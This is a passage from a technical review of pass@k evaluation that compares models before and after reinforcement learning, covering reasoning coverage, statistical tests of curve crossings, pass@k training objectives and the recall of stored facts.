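### Curves that cross, meet or stay apart

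Suppose an original model solves each question on a test with probability 0.02. Trained model A solves half the questions with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest. Trained model B solves each question with probability 0.45.

| k | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 50.0% | 90.8% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 50.0% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 50.0% | over 99.9% |
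| 256 | 99.4% | 50.0% | over 99.9% |

The original's curve crosses model A's at k = 35. Model A is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve half the test. Sharpening could produce this result if the original's most common answer was right on half the questions and wrong on the others.

The pass@k curves of the original model and model B meet. Model B solves only problems that the original could already solve, but it solves them much more reliably. Pass@k cannot show whether this is sharpening or an access gain, because it ignores how often the model gives each wrong answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that the gap between original and trained models also narrows on factual questions by the time k reaches 256.

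Now suppose the original model had a 0.02 chance of solving each question in one half of the set and no chance of solving the rest. Its curve would level off at 50%, and model B would stay ahead at every k. New knowledge should produce this pattern, but so would an original model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving each question in the other half.

Averages can also hide changes in which questions a model solves. If training enables a model to solve ten new questions but makes it fail ten it used to solve, pass@k at large k hardly changes. An evaluator should therefore list the questions each model solved as well as plot the curves.

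### The evidence that reinforcement learning narrows coverage

Yue and colleagues, whose entropy matching was described in an earlier section, made this test well known. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran these models on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024, and sampled up to 128 responses per question on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the AIME and AMC competition problems.

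The original models overtook the trained ones once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the set of university-level problems, the original 32B model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Results were similar on programming tests and on mathematics problems with images.

The original models also solved almost every problem that their trained versions solved. On AIME 2024, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of programming problems, another original model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including 19 that the original had solved.

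Distillation had the opposite effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k curve was well above that of the original model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. This shows that pass@k can detect wider coverage when a teacher supplies new solutions.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ran a more closely matched comparison. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with supervised fine-tuning and another, on the same problems, with a reinforcement learning method called DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems in a single try and the supervised model 36.0%. With 256 tries, the supervised model solved 66.9%, the original 63.2% and the DAPO model only 55.2%. On AIME 2025, however, DAPO raised the share solved within 256 tries from 50.0% to 56.7%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 63.3%.

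The detailed results from Yue and colleagues are also less uniform than their summary suggests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms. On MATH500 at k = 256, all six trained models scored between 96.4% and 97.4%, slightly above the original model's 96.2%. On new questions from the same source as the training data, three scored higher than the original and three scored lower.

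Longer training made the loss clearer. The table follows one of the six algorithms, GRPO, on those new questions.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised the single-try score by 14.9 points and lowered the score at k = 256 by 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised the single-try score by only 3.2 points and lowered the k = 256 score by 4.4. A developer could therefore have kept most of the gain and nearly all of the original model's coverage by stopping at step 150.

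### The perplexity check

Yue and colleagues also argue that the original model could already produce the trained model's reasoning as well as its answers. Their evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A response has low perplexity under a model if the model assigns its tokens high probability on average.

One study picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and sampled 16 responses per problem from each of two models, the original Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the original model as the most predictable of the original's own responses, which is what sharpening would produce.

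Two problems are too few to support a general conclusion, and a rare but decisive step may barely change perplexity. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Its perplexity is 1.11. If one of those tokens instead has a probability of one in a million, perplexity rises only to 1.13, yet the original model would almost never write that response. This matters because a few token choices can account for most of a gain, as the previous section's experiment showed by replacing about 4% of tokens.

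### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can reach the right answer by luck, and more tries make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such luck explains why original models catch up. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning, and used a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to check each solution several times.

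The original model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to K = 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the original model's training data ended. The trained model had little advantage on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the original soon found valid solutions, and none on Minerva.

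Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer could improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning, and that these reach the right answer 90% and 20% of the time respectively. If a right answer is rewarded with 1 and a wrong one with 0, the average reward is 0.41. Sound solutions average 0.49 above that and flawed ones 0.21 below it, so training favours sound reasoning even though nobody checks it. But this argument is about how often the model produces solutions that it already samples, so it is compatible with sharpening.

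Hand-checks by Yue and colleagues suggest the opposite. They read the solutions to questions that a model answered correctly on fewer than 5% of tries. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could guess without reasoning, the original had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

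These checks show that the original model's rare successes were often real, but the AIME sample is tiny and comes from a 7B model. The automatic judge covered far more solutions but could make errors. If it wrongly rejected the original's shorter or less orderly solutions, it would exaggerate the trained model's lead. In the temperature experiments by Wu and colleagues, the extra right answers from very large samples also came from faulty reasoning. Programming tests avoid much of this problem because code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, and Yue and colleagues found crossings there too.

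### Longer and different training

Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon or trained on too few kinds of task. The main example is ProRL, a long reinforcement learning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its developers reported that prolonged training expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested it with between 1,024 and 16,384 tries per question. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right on 96% of single tries and the original model on 12%, but both solved every question within 2,048 tries. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of tries. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% with one try and 30% with 1,024, while the original model rose from 4% to 40%.

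Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the original never solved and failed on 175 that the original did solve. Only 9 of the 48 were mathematics questions. Even two runs of the same model would differ on some questions by chance, but gains and losses should be about equal. The imbalance is therefore good evidence of a net loss, although training may also have added some real abilities.

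Several papers from 2026 report that reinforcement learning can widen coverage:

- *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The early rise may include simpler improvements, such as learning to give answers in the expected format.
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems outside the original model's reach at k = 256 became solvable during training. When the researchers limited updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original's.
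- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave the model a little help from a teacher on selected problems near the limit of its ability. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

Newly solvable problems are weak evidence on their own. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts. Some problems would therefore count as newly solvable without any training. The rise in pass@256 over a whole test does not have this flaw.

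Help from a teacher addresses a specific weakness of GRPO. If every response to a question fails, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that question. A hint that produces even one success gives training something to reinforce, but part of the new solution then comes from the teacher, as in distillation.

Training may also combine skills that the model already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed from the training data every puzzle whose solution used the pattern A/B + C or a longer pattern built from it. Qwen2.5-1.5B still learned to use these patterns. The original model could write them, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget.

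*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues on similar grounds that training can succeed on a task even if the original model never produces a complete solution. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gets each right 5% of the time. It completes all three about once in 8,000 tries, and has only a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 73% of the time. Whether this is an access gain or new knowledge depends on whether drawing 8,000 samples is a reasonable way to get the answer.

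### How certain the crossings are

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes that training did not expand what the model could solve. The pass@64 scores match 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 questions, the drop is a single question and could be due to chance.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the trained model to be significantly ahead at some smaller k and significantly behind at some larger k. The calculation also accounts for correlated errors between pass@k values at neighbouring k, which come from the same responses.

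Of nine public models tested at common length limits, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. It no longer met the standard after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. The curves crossed visibly for all four, but three of the crossings were not statistically supported.

A test can fail to confirm a crossing even when there is one. Yang estimates that one of these tests, with 1,000 questions and 256 responses to each, had only a 14% chance of confirming a real crossing of the expected size. Adding questions helps much more than drawing more responses to each. For about a million responses in total, 4,000 questions with 128 responses each gave an 88% chance of detecting a loss at large k, compared with 49% for 1,000 questions with 512 responses each.

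The length limit can also create or hide a crossing. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with the original model on the same 1,000 questions. An 8,000-token limit made the original look weaker than it was by cutting off 30.6% of its responses, compared with 12.2% of the trained model's, and the curves did not cross. They crossed at 16,000 tokens, but without statistical support, and at 32,000 tokens with clear support.

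The next test used 1,060 competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows the trained model's lead over its original.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

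Some crossings are therefore real, but the losses are small and not every model shows them. In a separate experiment, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested it on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 tries per problem. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the original model at about 200 tries and stayed behind. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the original throughout.

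### Why some questions are lost

Training can affect equally difficult problems very differently. The model ProRL started from solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 tries. ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 tries and the other in none. The results were almost the same in each half of the 128 responses, so chance does not explain the difference.

One reason is that pass@k ignores how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the right answer to each of two questions has a probability of 20%. On the first question, eight wrong answers have 10% each, and on the second, a single wrong answer has 80%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the right answer's probability to 33% on the first question and lowers it to 6% on the second.

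The lost questions in Yang's data fit this account. On average, training improved accuracy on the hard questions. The whole loss at large k came from 2% to 3% of the questions that the original model could solve. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, often the original's most common error. Even when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it still couldn't solve most of them. In the same training run, other questions that the original had solved only once in 128 or 256 tries typically became two to seven times as likely to be solved.

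*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which every gain at k = 1 leads to a loss at large k. One condition is that some hard questions can be solved only with strategies that training makes less common. If every question can also be solved another way, the curves need not cross, which may be why the two 7B models showed no clear loss.

### Limits of the test

Pass@k is nearly useless for multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing finds the right answer within 16 tries 99% of the time (1 − 0.75^16). Grading errors also inflate pass@k on open questions. If the grading program accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, a model that never solves the problem still has a 64% chance of passing at k = 1,024.

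Failing in every sample does not prove that a model lacks the answer. Its success rate could still be as high as 0.29% after 1,024 failures, or 0.037% after 8,192 (the upper limits of 95% confidence intervals). The prompt or temperature could also have caused the failures.

One success in thousands of tries also doesn't mean that the model knows the answer in any useful sense. A user without an answer key could not pick out the correct response, and a majority vote would discard it. The same success rate might be good enough for a programmer with a reliable set of tests, because a computer can check every attempt. An evaluator should therefore choose the largest k before sampling, based on how many attempts someone could realistically search and check, and report how often each question was solved.

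### Training for pass@k

Pass@k can also be a training objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the same credit for raising the success rate on a hard question from 0% to 10% as for raising it on an easy one from 90% to 100%, though the second is usually easier. Matrenok and colleagues show that maximising pass@k shifts effort towards harder questions.

The objective is the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k, minus the usual penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. Raising p slightly increases that chance by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. The best solution is therefore the same as in ordinary training with a different penalty for each question:

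β_eff = β / (k(1 − p*)^(k−1))

where p* is the success rate after training. At k = 4, a question with p* = 10% has about a third of the usual penalty, so training can change the model's answers more. A question with p* = 90% has 250 times the usual penalty, so training leaves it almost alone.

The next table uses this formula to calculate the best solution for β = 0.1.

| Original success rate | After ordinary training | After pass@4 training |
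|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 35% |
| 1 in 30 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 1 in 2 | over 99.9% | 72% |

Pass@4 training stops at a single-try success rate of 55% on the third question because at least one of four tries is then right 96% of the time, which leaves little to gain. It does more than ordinary training only on the question with a one-in-100,000 success rate, and a real training run would probably never sample a right answer to it. If the original model has no chance of answering a question correctly, neither objective changes its success rate.

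To apply the formula, Matrenok and colleagues sample 30 responses to each question from the original model before training, estimate its success rate, and adjust the reward or penalty based on that rate. A question with no successes in 30 tries gets the greatest weight, whether it is hard or impossible for the model.

They trained OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B on problems from MATH and tested them on AIME 2026, which is newer than both models. The gains from ordinary training shrank as the number of tries grew. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually gave a smaller gain on a single try but overtook ordinary training when the models had more tries.

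On the hardest MATH problems, training with k = 4 raised OLMo's pass@1 from 37.38% to 64.46% and its pass@16 from 81.80% to 92.45%. PKPO, an existing method that trains on groups of responses, reached 64.31% and 92.45% but needed 512,000 new responses during training, while the first method needed 128,000. A larger k did not always preserve more coverage, as Qwen's pass@16 was 89.43% after training with k = 2 and 88.29% with k = 4.

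The shape of a pass@k curve therefore depends on the training objective as well as on what the model has learned. A model trained for pass@k may still outperform the original at large k because training made rare successes more common and had little effect on easy questions. Matrenok and colleagues treat gains at large k as a sign of broader coverage, not as proof that the model has found reasoning strategies the original lacked.

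## What reinforcement learning does to factual recall

Factual questions are useful for detecting access gains. A model may solve a mathematics problem it has never seen, but it can't derive the name of a singer's record label. So if training on some facts makes a model better at recalling others, the model probably held those other facts already.

### Facts a model holds but does not express

Repeated sampling can miss what a model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this hidden knowledge in three small instruction-tuned models. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question:

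1. The model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers at T = 1.
2. A judge model marked the answers right or wrong, and the researchers added the reference answer if it had not appeared.
3. A scoring method gave each answer a number.
4. The researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one. The knowledge score was the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher number.

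They compared three scores based on the model's output with one based on its internal state. The output scores were the answer's probability, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and P(True), the model's own rating of whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to predict from the model's hidden state whether an answer was right.

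One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Two candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were right and four were wrong, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 76%. Answer probability ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight, even though "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

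Across the three models, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer but the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

Luck is unlikely to explain all of these cases. They make up about 16% of the questions with no right sample, while random scoring would put the right answer first about 1% of the time if there were 100 different wrong answers. But the probe was trained on questions about the same four relations, so it may have learned what a typical author or record label looks like. Recognising an answer is also easier than recalling it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% with greedy decoding to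 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the samples.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test for hidden knowledge without examining the model's internals. In two tasks, they show the model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to a fact and test whether it can supply the fact. They count the fact as encoded if the model usually succeeds on at least one of these tasks, and as known only if it also usually succeeds on all four questions asked without the passage. Two of those questions ask for the fact in one direction (where a band first played) and two in the other (which band first played there).

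Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. The definitions exaggerate this gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as directly recalled only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would meet the first standard 99% of the time and the second only 66% of the time. Still, GPT-5 could answer questions in the easier direction for only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so the strict definition of recall does not explain the whole gap.

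### Training models to recall facts

*Beyond Reasoning* is the most detailed test of whether reinforcement learning can close such gaps. It trained three models with GRPO on closed-book questions, which a model must answer without consulting documents. The prompt asked for a short answer with no reasoning. Each model gave five answers to each training question at T = 1, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if a judge model accepted it and 0 otherwise. Training went through the questions eight times.

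The researchers also removed every test question about the same fact as a training question. This cut the test set for Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, from 3,610 questions to 3,300. The table shows percent accuracy with greedy decoding before and after training.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.54 → 69.89 | 54.86 → 65.85 | 49.39 → 59.94 |
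| Natural Questions | 30.15 → 46.39 | 22.79 → 36.91 | 21.42 → 34.12 |
| PopQA | 23.52 → 31.44 | 21.07 → 27.48 | 16.96 → 22.27 |
| SimpleQA | 5.43 → 4.74 | 3.56 → 4.33 | 4.15 → 3.88 |

Scores on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions, did not improve. Llama's score fell by 0.69 points, which is only 15 of the 2,192 questions. The models rarely answered these questions correctly before training, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

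All three original models had already been instruction-tuned, so some of the gains may come from restoring access to facts that instruction tuning had reduced. Testing the pretrained checkpoints on the same questions would help settle this.

Other training methods scored lower than reinforcement learning on Natural Questions. Llama reached 29.45% after supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, 30.48% after DPO and 36.70% after repeated fine-tuning on its own correct answers. On PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, supervised fine-tuning came close to reinforcement learning, with 29.52% for Llama and 22.07% for Qwen. The gain from reinforcement learning also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which rose from 34.64% to 49.61% on Natural Questions.

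Part of the measured gain came from answers becoming easier to grade. The researchers compared the judge's grades with human grades on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 11 of the 56 right answers from before training and only 5 of the 64 from after. If the same error rates applied to Llama on Natural Questions, its true accuracy would have risen from about 37.5% to 50.3%, a gain of 13 points instead of 16. This correction is rough because the sample is small and mixes models and datasets.

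Learning a better answer format is unlikely to explain most of the rest. Rewarding only exact matches with the reference answer should teach format at least as well, but it raised Llama's score to just 32.12%. The researchers attribute that small gain to how rarely the model earned a reward under exact matching.

The gain also depends on the training set-up. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the method as a baseline but trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and gave the model some related facts with each question. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy barely changed on Natural Questions (28.7% to 28.5%), TriviaQA (51.6% to 52.0%) and PopQA (18.0% to 18.3%). The model may have learned to use the supplied facts instead of its own memory. *Beyond Reasoning* supplied no such facts, and its gains carried over from one dataset to another, except when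 SimpleQA was involved.

### Sharpening, access gain or new knowledge

Sharpening explains little of the improvement. The scores before and after training both come from greedy decoding, so the original model was already at the lowest possible temperature. Taking a majority vote over 32 of its samples added little, and using 8, 16 or 64 samples instead made no meaningful difference. If training had only strengthened the original model's most common answers, voting should have produced a similar gain.

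Voting grouped answers by matching text, so different wordings of the same answer could have split the vote. This is probably a minor problem, because choosing the most probable of 1,000 samples in the hidden-knowledge experiment also raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 22.3%.

New knowledge is also unlikely to explain most of the gain, because training did not include the test facts. Repeated sampling showed that the original models could already produce most of the answers. The trained models did as well with one or two samples as the original models did with 16 or 32, and with 256 samples the two performed almost equally.

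Some of those late successes could be lucky guesses, though, so the curves meeting is better evidence when the answer is an unusual name than when there are few plausible answers, as with years.

The clearest evidence for an access gain comes from questions that the original model got wrong with greedy decoding. For each question, the researchers sampled 128 answers from the original model and counted how many were right, a measure they call accessibility. The repair rate is the share of these questions that the trained model answered correctly with greedy decoding.

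| Right answers in 128 samples | Repair rate on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Questions in the bottom row needed little more than sharpening. The right answer already made up over half of the samples, and greedy decoding probably missed it because the answer had several wordings or because the judge made a mistake. In the middle row, the right answer had a probability of only about 10%. A wrong answer must have been more common on many of those questions, so sharpening would have made the right one even rarer. Training still fixed about half of the questions in the middle row, which is consistent with an access gain.

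Repair rates count only changes from wrong to right. The rise in overall accuracy shows that these clearly outnumbered changes in the other direction.

The top row is harder to interpret. Some of these right answers were probably too rare to appear in 128 samples, which would make their repairs ordinary access gains. Others may involve hidden knowledge that even 1,000 samples would miss. The trained model may also have become better at guessing. Deduplication kept test questions that shared an answer with a training question but asked about a different subject, so a model could benefit from learning which answers are common. Grading errors could also contribute, because the judge might have rejected the same awkwardly worded right answer 128 times.

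The paper concludes that training brought out deeply suppressed facts, but its data do not rule out other explanations, such as guessing. An evaluator could test these by drawing several thousand more samples, trying other prompts, having people check the rejected answers and applying a probe. The share of wrong answers that training corrects, measured on facts that could not have been in the original model's training data, would estimate how much guessing contributes.

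This uncertainty affects only a small part of the total gain. Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data. If they made up a similar share of the test and training corrected 6% to 13% of them, those corrections would account for only one or two points of Llama's 16-point gain.

### Which training questions produced the gain

*Beyond Reasoning* also reports which training questions were most useful. The researchers sorted the TriviaQA and Natural Questions training questions by accessibility and trained separate models on the same number of questions from each group. They left out questions with one or two right answers because such low counts could easily be due to chance. The table shows how much of the gain from the full training set training on each group recovered, averaged over the models and both datasets.

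| Right answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

Combining the first two groups recovered the whole gain, with a somewhat larger training set. Surprisingly, the hardest questions were the most useful, even though GRPO has nothing to reinforce when none of the sampled answers to a question is correct.

The explanation is that training samples each question another 40 times, with five answers on each of eight passes. A question with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 53% chance of yielding no right answer in 128 samples, but an 18% chance of yielding at least one during training. Among 1,800 such questions, more than 300 would earn a reward. The average reward on this group did start close to zero and then rise steadily.

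GRPO also gives rare successes more weight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in five is right, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer gets (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2. If four of the five are right, each right answer gets only 0.5. If all five are right, they all get zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

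None of this shows that the model already knew the answers to these training questions, because reinforcement learning can teach it a fact by rewarding correct guesses. The evidence for better recall is the improvement on test questions about other facts.

### Separating exposure from access

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated training facts from test facts more strictly. They trained Qwen3-8B on PopQA questions that it got wrong and whose subject and answer never occurred together in a large body of text. They tested it on facts whose subject and answer often occurred together in that text. The model had probably seen these facts in pretraining but had failed to recall them in three runs. The two sets also covered different relations, so the model was trained on one kind of fact and tested on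 another.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 0.96%. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the scores were 7.05% and 0.64%. The untrained model might have answered some of these questions on a fourth try, but that would have helped the supervised model too, so it can't explain the difference.

The test was small. The reported percentages for Qwen3-8B match a set of 208 questions, with 21 right answers (10.1%) in one case and two (0.96%) in the other. The difference is too large to be chance, but with so few questions the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

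Better guessing is again a possible explanation. If the model had never seen the training facts, it could earn rewards only by guessing or inferring the answers. Some PopQA questions are about a person's occupation or country, which a name can suggest. Testing the trained model on facts that were both unfamiliar and of a new kind would show how much of the 10.1% comes from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the training method to find out which part of it mattered.

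| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on the test facts |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference answers | 0.96% |
| Fine-tuning on its own right answers, sampled once | 2.40% |
| Fine-tuning on its own right answers, sampled again for every batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO with answers sampled once | 3.37% |
| GRPO with answers sampled again every epoch | 7.69% |
| GRPO with answers sampled again before every update | 10.1% |

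Fresh samples mattered most. Once the samples were fresh, penalising wrong answers, which GRPO does and fine-tuning on right answers does not, added almost nothing. *Beyond Reasoning* reached a different conclusion because GRPO beat repeated fine-tuning on right answers by about 10 points for Llama on Natural Questions. But that fine-tuning drew new samples only once per pass through the data, so stale samples may explain part of the difference that the paper attributes to the missing penalty.

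### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Letting a model reason before it answers can also help it recall facts, even when the question needs no deduction. The cleanest evidence comes from models that let users switch reasoning on and off, because the weights stay the same. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B in *Thinking to Recall* on 2,000 factual questions, most of them about a single fact. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model at every k up to 100, and the gap often widened as k grew. Even many samples from an original model answering without reasoning can therefore miss answers that the model is able to give.

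Gekhman and colleagues found two reasons why this works. One is that extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model scored 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching to reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. Accuracy fell again when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

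The other reason is that related facts act as cues. The model gave the wrong name when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly after listing the kings in order. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement of the answer, and supplied the rest as context. This recovered much of the benefit of reasoning even with reasoning switched off.

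False facts in a model's reasoning make its answer less likely to be right. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of responses were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller difference remained among responses to the same question.

Reasoning seems to help mainly with facts that the model has encoded. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5% to 20% of those that were not encoded.

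Prompts can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues asked models to choose the right description of a medical code. DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% when it answered directly, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 77.8%. When prompted to work through the hierarchy of codes first, they scored 71.7% and 79.2%, which closed about two thirds of the gap without any training. The two models differ in more than one training step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

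Reinforcement learning can also improve recall in a model that already reasons. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA with rewards for correct answers. They graded responses by exact match, which requires the same text as a reference answer, and by extracted recall, which uses another model to pick out the answer and then checks whether that answer contains a reference answer.

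| Test | Gain in exact match | Gain in extracted recall |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Natural Questions | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| HotpotQA | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| SimpleQA | 1.5 | 0.6 (not significant) |

Nearly two thirds of the exact-match gain on TriviaQA came from giving answers in the expected form. The remaining 9.9 points came from better answers, and the improvement carried over to other datasets, with smaller gains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

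However, the model's reasoning did not look much better. It grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and when training corrected an answer, the right answer often just appeared earlier. Ma and Hewitt see better calibration and better reasoning as points on a spectrum. Majority votes from the original model would help show how much of the 9.9 points is sharpening.

### Supervised training on new facts

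Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but it can also damage recall of others. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* describes an experiment with Google's pretrained model PaLM 2-S. The researchers gave the model ten different prompts for each fact, and took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5 for each prompt. They counted the fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

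The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. The unknown facts had done almost no harm by then, but they did harm if training went on longer and the model learned them.

A simple formula describes the pattern:

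test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Suppose half of the training facts are unknown. A model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the other half as well, it should score about 36.4%.

When every training fact was unknown to the model, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning was 55.8% after 50 epochs, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also reports that errors increase as the share of unknown facts rises, including errors on unrelated kinds of fact.

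This seems to conflict with the finding that the best training data for reinforcement learning were questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples. But supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the reference answer even when the model has no basis for giving it. GRPO can reinforce only right answers that the model has produced, so it skips many of the facts that the model lacks.

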